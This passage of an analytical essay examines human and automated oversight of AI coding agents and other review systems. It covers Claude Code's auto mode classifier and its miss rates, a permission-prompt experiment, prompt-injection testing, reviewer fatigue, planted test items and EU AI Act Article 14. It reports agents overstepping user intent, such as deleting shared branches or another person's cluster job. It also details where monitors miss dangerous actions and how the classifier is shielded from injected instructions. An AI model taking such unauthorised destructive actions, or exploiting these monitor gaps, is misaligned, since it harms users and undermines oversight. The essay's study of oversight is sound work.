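Users rejected plans 13 times as often as they refused individual commands, so they evidently read many of the plans. They see a plan before the agent has done much work, and it describes the whole task in ordinary language and requires one decision instead of dozens. Individual commands come up mid-task and often take effort to read, and refusing one delays the work.

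This doesn't mean that users are better at noticing danger in plans, since they may reject a plan because they want a different design or a smaller change. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then count how many in each group refused it.

Approving a plan also leaves open how the agent will carry it out. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine, though someone who read the exact command might have noticed the problem.

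Claude Code's plan mode blocks only edits, as Aleinikov (2026) points out in *Claude Code Modes Compared*. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can run commands while planning if an automated check approves them. Reviewing the plan is a good use of the user's attention because only the user knows what they want. But the commands also need a check, and there is only weak evidence that people can provide it.

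### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approval had no effect. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, its automated check, on the same commands.

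| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic published the number of commands stopped only by auto mode (800), the number stopped only by testers (6), and the totals for refused and blocked commands. The other figures are calculated from these.

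The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, which Turan's simulation assumed. Even early in a session, though, the testers did worse than Turan's simulated reviewer at its most tired.

Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue during it explains only a small part of the failure. They may have learned to click through prompts before the study, or not understood the commands. Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5% either, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

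The most serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own projects, and deleting files in the study's environment harmed nobody. A developer whose company's database is at risk may read the prompts more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to try harder, so the study could also have overstated how attentive developers ordinarily are.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits commercially if customers let agents run for longer. The test commands were "clearly dangerous", which may mean they resembled the ones auto mode was designed to block. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. A more convincing study would show consenting developers fake prompts for dangerous commands while they worked on their own projects, and count how many harmless commands the developers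 and the automated check each refused.

Still, developers at work would have to catch dangerous commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match auto mode in this experiment. The testers' result and the usage figures give a rough estimate of how much protection prompts provide. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. This assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts.

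### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's March paper explains the steps:

1. The agent can use tools that only read or search, because they can't change anything. It can also run commands covered by the user's narrow rules, such as one that permits a program for formatting code. Auto mode suspends broad rules like the one for Python.
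2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder, since the user can inspect and undo those edits later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. In the first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no to blocking the action, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it lets the action pass, the action runs.
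5. If it flags the action, a second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning in writing, and makes the final decision.

The classifier applies more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, switching off security logs, and skipping review of changes to shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the specific action. In another example from the paper, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job could belong to someone else.

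The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and prevents instructions planted in a file from reaching it. But the classifier has no way to check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

The second step relies on a later check of the edits, which at Anthropic need not be done by a person. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a team that tries to minimise human review time without causing more incidents or more reverts (changes that engineers have to undo). Low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass automated reviews, according to a summary on a Japanese technology site, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*. The number of changes merged more than doubled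 between June and September, while the share reverted fell by over 40%, which implies that the total number of reverts was roughly level or slightly higher. The team has unusually thorough automated tests, so other companies can't assume that unread edits will be as safe for them.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Before releasing auto mode, Anthropic measured false alarms using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses using 52 overeager actions from real sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

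| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about 9 of them and block about 850 harmless actions. With both stages, auto mode would catch about 8 and block 40 harmless actions. The second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it let through. If half of all actions were dangerous, the reduction in false alarms would not justify letting more dangerous actions through.

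The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, about 9 of which got through. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might miss more of those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The missing information was what the user had meant, and the user could have supplied it in a few seconds.

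The paper therefore calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, though it is a large improvement for someone who has turned prompts off. The August experiment suggests that careful reviewers are rare, but a company that employs one would lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

Auto mode missed 17% of commands in the March test and 11% in the August experiment, but the lower rate should not be read as an improvement because the tests used different kinds of cases. The March test used subtle cases from real work, while the August experiment used commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic had also changed the classifier between the two.

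### When auto mode asks a person

When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. A false alarm therefore usually requires one extra attempt by the agent and none of the user's time. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and goes back to prompting the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user, the program ends the session.

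Occasional false alarms are unlikely to trigger these limits. At a rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to produce 20 false alarms. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent keeps trying something dangerous or that the settings are wrong. For example, Help Net Security notes that auto mode may block routine uploads to a company's own storage until an administrator lists that storage as trusted. Either way, the user has a good reason to pay attention, which is seldom true of an ordinary permission prompt.

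OpenAI's system asks people less often than it blocks actions. In the set of 10,000 actions, its automated reviewer refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of them and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Manual approval would have required 720 interruptions, or 240 times as many. Trębacz and colleagues give a general ratio of about 200 to 1 and caution that it varies with the work and the settings. These figures show how much less people have to review, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or whether all 7 refusals were justified.

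The number of blocks doesn't show whether a check is working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published by Anthropic, cites a report from the payroll software company Gusto that about 10% of its sessions included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checked 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block, so Gusto's figure could consist entirely of false alarms. One Gusto engineer found the blocks he encountered reasonable, which is better evidence but only one person's experience.

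### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database.

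Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate of harm at every other severity level Anthropic examined. These sessions involved real work, unlike the experiment with paid testers.

The comparison is weak because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manually approved sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The true flagging rates could just as easily favour auto mode, but Anthropic published neither those rates nor the number of sessions in each group.

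Users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, which would produce more serious accidents in that group even if their reviewing helped. A Gusto engineer quoted by Vorwerck, for example, uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when the agent is changing live infrastructure. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer without interruption and so probably include more actions. If so, comparing accidents per session makes auto mode look riskier than comparing them per action would.

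The model that scored the sessions may also have made mistakes, and a company grading its own product has reason to publish a favourable result. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it doesn't show how much safer, and differences in the kind of work could explain the gap.

### Doubts about the new default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans on 14 August 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees with the main argument that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe. But he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment.

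Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test for prompt injection, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tried with auto mode on. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package that the agent has an apparently ordinary reason to install. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Replit's separate databases follow the same principle.

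*Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that a default also applies to people who have never thought about the choice. Vonk had already switched to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the risk. Some of the people who get it by default may be careful reviewers, for whom auto mode is worse. If the experiment is any guide, a larger number were probably approving prompts without checking them and will be safer.

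No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human reviewers. OpenAI's data support the claim that an automated reviewer can save a lot of time, but they don't include a test of how people respond to a dangerous prompt. A replication would be especially valuable because Anthropic has already acted on the result. By late September, auto mode was the default on every plan for people using Claude Code in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most of its Claude apps. Many users of those apps are not programmers and could not judge a shell command if asked to approve one.

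Some prompts remain in every mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code does not automatically approve commands it recognises as deleting critical folders, or tools an organisation has marked as needing approval. Companies can add other prompts. For example, an engineer at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck.

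Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is sensible, but the user has to recognise that a task is high-stakes and switch modes before the agent begins. Someone who asks for help with a slow web page may not know that the agent will need to change a live database. To avoid relying on users to predict this, an organisation can require approval whenever the agent uses the database tool, whichever mode the user has chosen.

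## Ways to match review to risk

Before a company requires approval for every change to its live database, it has to decide that such changes are dangerous enough to need it. Where reviewers can't examine everything, someone has to make similar decisions about all the work. Most methods for matching review to risk improve one term in the formula for harmful items getting through, such as the share of work that bypasses review, but make another worse.

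### Sorting work by possible harm

Risk tiering sorts items by possible harm and gives each class a different amount of review. The usual criteria are how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how many people it would affect. The table applies these criteria to four actions and lists a plausible review for each.

| Action | Worst likely harm | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Plausible review |
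|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake in an internal guide | Trivial | In seconds | A few colleagues | None, apart from occasional sampling |
| Change how a shop's website shows prices | Lost sales | In minutes, if the old version is ready | Every customer | Automated tests, a colleague, and release in stages |
| Inject a paralysing drug | Death | No | One patient | A check that staff can skip only in an emergency |
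| Adopt a formula for calculating benefit debts | Severe hardship | Only partly | Hundreds of thousands of people | Independent legal review before first use |

The last row concerns a rule rather than a single decision. A scheme that classed individual Robodebt debts by risk would have put most of them in a low class, because one notice might have looked like a modest demand that the department could later withdraw. But the averaging formula behind the notices belonged in the highest class.

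It is safer to put anything that could kill someone or destroy irreplaceable data in the top class, whatever its other ratings, than to combine the answers into a score. Suppose a company rates severity, irreversibility and reach from 1 to 3 and multiplies the ratings. A fatal injection scores 9 (3 × 3 × 1) because it affects only one patient. An embarrassing email to every customer also scores 9 (1 × 3 × 3) because nobody can unsend it.

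Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI agents that accompanies the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend matching human approval to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They cite Singapore government guidance that gives four triggers for asking a person: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. The trigger for unusual behaviour is useful because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular danger. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, also varied human review by risk. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and declined the riskiest tasks.

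Bengio and colleagues show that companies and governments have settled on similar schemes, but this agreement isn't evidence that the schemes prevent harm. Hospitals' tiered drug warnings suggest that a hard stop works for the top tier, but the effect of milder labels is uncertain.

Tiering also gives people a reason to mislabel their work. If a low-risk change takes an hour to approve and a high-risk one takes a week, a team with a deadline will be inclined to see its change as low-risk. The organisation can make this harder by basing the risk class on facts the requester doesn't control, such as which database a change affects or how much money it moves. Someone might still split a £100,000 payment into eleven payments below a £10,000 limit, so the system has to add up related requests. A colleague from outside the team can examine a random sample of the low-risk class, which would reveal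 honest mistakes as well as evasion. Making high-risk review faster also reduces the temptation to mislabel.

### Working out how much review is possible

Suppose a system flags 600 items a day and each takes four minutes to examine properly, for a total of 40 hours. Two reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours a day have 12 hours between them, enough for 180 items. Examining all 600 would take seven reviewers. If the organisation tells the two to clear the queue anyway, they will have 72 seconds for each item.

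The organisation therefore has to decide what to do with the other 420. It could improve the filter so that it flags fewer harmless items, have a program check whatever fixed rules can settle, let some items through and review a sample afterwards, or refuse them. Refusing them blocks a lot of legitimate work if most are harmless, and letting them through is dangerous if the harm is permanent. If the organisation doesn't decide, reviewers will try to get through all the items by reading less of each one.

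Even 180 items a day is too many in practice, because items don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some take longer than others, standard queueing theory gives the average wait for a single reviewer as roughly

average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. With four-minute reviews, an item waits 16 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 76 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. The last few items added to a reviewer's day therefore delay everyone else's work the most, and delay encourages workarounds.

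*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. It also suggests tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each item while approving the same share, which could mean their attention is fading. The paper warns that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and can distort how people work. For example, a reviewer who knows they are being timed can leave each item open for longer.

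The right limit on a reviewer's workload is hard to set. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, a limit of 50 prompts would have avoided the worst of the decline in attention, but testers were approving most of the dangerous commands even before they reached it. A limit gives reviewers time to read, but they also need the knowledge and motivation to read well.

### Checking a random sample afterwards

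Suppose the two reviewers check 150 flagged items a day before they take effect, which takes ten hours, and the other 450 take effect without prior review. The reviewers use their remaining two hours to check 30 of those 450, chosen at random. Over 20 working days, they check 600 of the 9,000 unflagged items.

If 6 of the 600 are harmful, the estimated rate is 1%, or about 90 harmful items among the 9,000. Suppose the reviewers also stopped 60 harmful items that month. Then about 90 of 150 harmful items got through, a miss rate of 60%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six harmful items. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.2%, which puts the miss rate between about 35% and 76%.

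This estimate leaves out harmful items that the reviewers approved or the system never flagged. Checking random samples of approved and unflagged items would fill the gap, provided that whoever re-examines an approved item doesn't know it was approved, since that could influence their judgement. If reviewers instead choose items that look suspicious, they will probably find more harm, but they can't use the result to estimate the overall rate.

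Even if a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful items could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a clean sample of 600, the rate could be as high as 0.5%, or 45 harmful items among the 9,000. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 items are harmful would take a clean sample of about 3,000, which would take 200 hours to review.

It takes many harmless actions to show that an AI agent is reliable. Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, but one that has taken 300 harmless actions could still cause harm once in every 100. Its record is also relevant only to similar work, since 300 correct spelling changes are no evidence that it can safely delete files.

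Sampling takes place after the action, so it can reduce future harm but can't prevent harm from the action itself. An insurer that finds a wrongly refused claim can pay it a month late and look for others like it, but a hospital can't take back an injection. Sampling is also unlikely to catch a single disastrous mistake, because in this example each unreviewed item has only a 1 in 15 chance of being in the sample. It suits work where the organisation can correct mistakes, but work that could do irreversible harm needs a check beforehand.

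### Why people miss rare items

Even with enough time, reviewers tend to miss harmful items if they rarely see one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of objects, and concluded that rarity leads to "disturbingly inaccurate performance". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often.

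The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Six radiologists later examined the same 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer, and they missed a much smaller share. Because the scans were the same, harder cases can't explain the difference, though radiologists in a special session may also have been trying harder.

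The rarity of each kind of error matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise because players had little practice with them. Similarly, a reviewer who often sees small accounting errors could become good at finding them and still miss the year's only fraudulent invoice.

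People who expect to find nothing may miss targets because they stop searching sooner or require stronger evidence before deciding that something is a target. Some misses are slips, in which a person presses "nothing here" out of habit and realises the mistake a moment later. Letting reviewers take back an approval for a short period would help with slips, but not with items they never noticed.

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and attempts to fix this by forcing a more thorough search have mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review these attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still did worse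 when targets were rare. The evidence is mixed on whether having a second person search reduces the effect.

Forced delays have failed, so requiring a minimum review time may not solve the problem of doctors signing medical denials in seconds. The requirement would give doctors time to read carefully, but a doctor who expects to find nothing wrong could let the time pass without reading.

A good filter may also help by making harmful items less rare in the reviewer's queue. In the invented example of 1,000 actions a day, 5 of them harmful, the filter sent 50 to review, 4 of them harmful, so the harmful share rose from 0.5% to 8%. If reviewers of office work behave like people searching pictures, they would catch more of the harmful items they see, even without extra time for each one. However, most of these experiments involved finding a shape in an image, and reading a contract or a command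 is a different task.

### Planted test items

Another way to make targets less rare is to add fake ones. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-like shapes. In the basic version, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. In another, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Some students got these in a block, where half contained a T. For others, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the task. Both methods helped students find more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the block method also improved detection in an earlier test, but increased false alarms.

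In further experiments, students had to look for either a T or an O, and the planted displays helped most with whichever letter they contained more often. Eye tracking showed that the students' eyes went more readily to shapes resembling the planted letter, but that they didn't inspect more of the display. Planted fraud in invoices would therefore probably not help a reviewer notice a dangerous contract clause. Feedback also seemed to matter less in the experiments than the impression that targets were common.

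The students also saw many planted items. With the scattered method, one display in six was planted, which raised the share containing a T from 10% to 25%. To match that rate, two reviewers who can examine 180 items a day between them would have to use two of their 12 hours on 30 fakes. Airports plant far fewer. Their X-ray machines add an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags, record whether the screener notices it, and then reveal that it was a test.

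*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted test cases did not improve sensitivity, the share of cancers found, over having two people screen each case. Planted cases may still be cheaper than a second reader for every case, and they can also be used to measure how well reviewers are doing.

In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined this use in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They compared four years of planted-image scores from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and nearly 1.2 million images, with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who noticed more planted images also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with an average chance of passing a covert test (79%), a planted-image score one standard deviation higher corresponds to a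 chance of about 85%.

But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. The images can be easier to spot because some don't fit the bag properly, and screeners may come to recognise them. So a screener who catches 90% of planted images may not catch 90% of real weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever meet planted threats may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. Frequent covert tests help because they lead screeners to expect real threats too.

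A screener's score is unreliable if it is based on only a few planted images. In the first half-year, each screener had to be tested on 93 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. By the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners had become so good at the test that their scores were nearly the same. Buser and colleagues recommend reaching at least 80% before an employer uses the scores to make decisions about individuals, such as requiring extra training. Reaching 80% took between 159 and 324 images per screener.

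Few office reviewers would see that many. A reviewer who checked 90 items a day, 3% of them fakes, would take about 37 working days to see 100 fakes. A reviewer who caught 16 of 20 fakes would score 80%, but with so few fakes the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. An organisation can get useful results sooner by pooling its reviewers' scores to assess the review process rather than individual reviewers.

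Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' work. A reviewer who misses them would get a break, a different task or more training. A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's experiment, where only the text on the screen changed. Reviewers should also know that tests occur, though not when. Otherwise, the first person to discover one may think the employer is setting traps.

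### Measuring the incentive to bypass a check

Planted items can't show how much work never reaches a reviewer. Machine-safety engineers have long studied a similar problem. Many factory machines have an interlock, a device that stops the machine when someone opens its guard. Workers sometimes defeat it by fitting a spare part into the switch, so that the machine registers the guard as closed when it is open.

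The international standard ISO 14119 treats the defeat of interlocks partly as a design fault. The current version, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), has a clause on designing machines to minimise the motivation to defeat their interlocks. According to SHP Online, a workplace safety news site, the standard covers two approaches. Designers can make interlocks harder to defeat, for example by putting the switch out of reach or using coded parts that a substitute can't imitate. They can also reduce the incentive to defeat interlocks by ensuring that they don't slow the work down.

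*MaSeM*, a web tool from DGUV, the umbrella organisation for Germany's statutory accident insurers, helps designers assess workers' incentive to defeat a particular guard. It starts from what a worker would gain by doing so during a task. If the guard hinders the task or makes it impossible, the worker has an incentive to defeat it.

The concern grew after a German investigation that began in 2003. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, collected estimates from about 1,000 safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to a DGUV press release, the experts thought workers had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, some permanently and some only for certain tasks. Most of the affected machines examined in detail were recent models that carried the European safety mark, so old technology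 wasn't the main cause.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. Their average estimate for 2020 to 2022 was lower overall, at 27.2% of machines, but 39.6% in wood and metal companies. The earlier investigation concentrated on metalworking, so the later survey doesn't suggest much improvement in that sector, although 57% of respondents thought the problem had become less common over ten years. Both surveys' figures are estimates, not counts, and people who answer a survey on tampering may have seen more of it than others.

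Respondents said that workers most often defeat safeguards when finding and clearing faults (63%), setting up a machine (52%) or repairing it (51%). In these tasks, people need to see the machine move, which a closed guard prevents. Some 45% said that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches in but don't otherwise obstruct the work. Where managers tolerated tampering, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage tampering, but managers may also tolerate it because the guards make the work impossible.

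An organisation could assess an approval gate in the same way, by comparing how long each task takes with and without it.

| Task | Time with the gate | Time with the workaround | A way to reduce the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new employee needs files | Up to four months | A minute, with a colleague's login | Temporary access on the first day |
| An office worker wants AI to summarise a public report | Eight weeks, if four reviews run one after another | A minute, with a personal account | Immediate approval for public information |
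| An engineer needs to diagnose a fault in a live system | Up to a week, if a board meets weekly | Minutes, with permissions left over from an earlier job | Permission to read the system but not change it |

The last solution resembles a special mode that lets a technician watch a machine run slowly with its guard open. The assessment has to include the people who do the work, because a manager may not know which tasks the gate obstructs. It also can't remove every incentive to bypass a check. If a check necessarily takes an hour and bypassing it takes a minute, some incentive will remain however well the check is designed, so the organisation will also need to make bypassing harder.

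### Emergency routes

Some work can't wait for any review. A doctor may need a drug within seconds, and an engineer may need to repair a payment system at 3 a.m. ISO 14119 allows for similar situations in its section on guards that lock, which includes an "escape release" for someone trapped inside and an "emergency release". A check with no way to bypass it in an emergency can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, like the near-hard stop on prescriptions that delayed treatment for several patients.

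The emergency route can become the normal one, as it apparently had at Vanderbilt. An organisation can limit this by recording who used the route, when, and for what, and having someone else examine each use the next day. Permission should expire after the emergency and cover only what the emergency requires. At Vanderbilt, a nurse could use the same override whether a patient needed the drug immediately or could wait a few minutes for it.

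Reviewing each use also shows whether the route is still exceptional. If staff use it five times a day and each review takes four minutes, the reviews take 20 minutes. If they use it 100 times a day, the reviews take almost seven hours, and staff are probably using the route to avoid a slow approval process rather than to handle emergencies. Punishing every doubtful use would be a mistake, because staff might hesitate in a real emergency or find a workaround that leaves no record. Like sampling, review afterwards can't undo a fatal injection. For the most dangerous actions, the route might therefore keep one quick check, such as a colleague reading the drug's name aloud.

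### Making reviewers think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues argue for adding obstacles to review, whereas an emergency route removes them. They think AI agents gradually weaken the skills and attention people need to oversee them, and that smooth, agreeable interfaces make this worse. One of their remedies is "strategic friction", which makes a reviewer think before approving. For example, the reviewer might have to record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

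This position paper doesn't test its proposals. The best-known experiment on the idea is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutrients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted wrong advice less often than people who received the advice immediately with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the three designs helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than they helped other people.

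Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike such designs. Their dislike matters more at work than in an experiment because employees, unlike participants, can often switch the interface off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts off, even though those prompts required only a click. If each prompt required a written reason, more users would probably turn them off, and many of the rest might type "ok". The extra step could also weaken other checks by drawing on the same compliance budget.

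Friction is more promising when the reviewer isn't the person waiting for the work. An insurance doctor whose job is to review claims loses less by writing down a reason than a programmer who wants to finish a task. But if recording a decision first adds one minute to a four-minute review, two reviewers can examine only 144 items a day instead of 180. If harmful items are equally common throughout the queue, the reviewers must then catch a 25% larger share of the harmful items they see (for example, 75% instead of 60%) to stop as many as before. If the organisation adds the extra minute only for the 20 riskiest items, the reviewers can still examine 175.

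The type of friction also matters. A waiting period or a second "are you sure?" takes time but requires no thought, and people soon learn to click through it. Asking reviewers to type the name of the database about to be deleted at least makes them look at it. An organisation could test whether this extra step works by planting the same test items for reviewers with and without it, and counting how many people find a way around it.

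### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that assesses job applicants or decides who can receive public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also requires measures that help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, which is a form of risk tiering. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

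These duties cover what a reviewer must be able to do, but they set no maximum workload or minimum share of errors to catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance rules in general for containing little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A company could give a reviewer training, authority and a stop button, then send them 600 items a day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

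Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a system scans 100,000 people who aren't on the list and wrongly matches 100 of them. If a single checker wrongly confirms 10% of these matches, police might stop 10 innocent people. A second checker with the same error rate would reduce this to 1 if the two made mistakes independently, but the number could stay near 10 if the same close resemblances fooled both. The second person should therefore not know what the first decided, which is a sensible reading of "separately".

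The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check could cause a dangerous delay when police are looking for a kidnapped child. But a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so a broad exception would remove the check for some of the people who need it most. A country could instead let officers act on one person's verification in an emergency and require a second person to check the match immediately afterwards.

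None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including biometric identification and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to measure whether their reviewers catch mistakes, though Article 14 does not explicitly require them to publish the results.

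### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Green found that they rely on people to do things that, according to the research, people do badly, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt without correction. A government can defend such an algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

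Although Cigna is a private company, it defends PxDx in the same way, by saying that its doctors make the decisions. If the patients' allegations are true, requiring a doctor's review made the denials look legitimate but did little to correct them.

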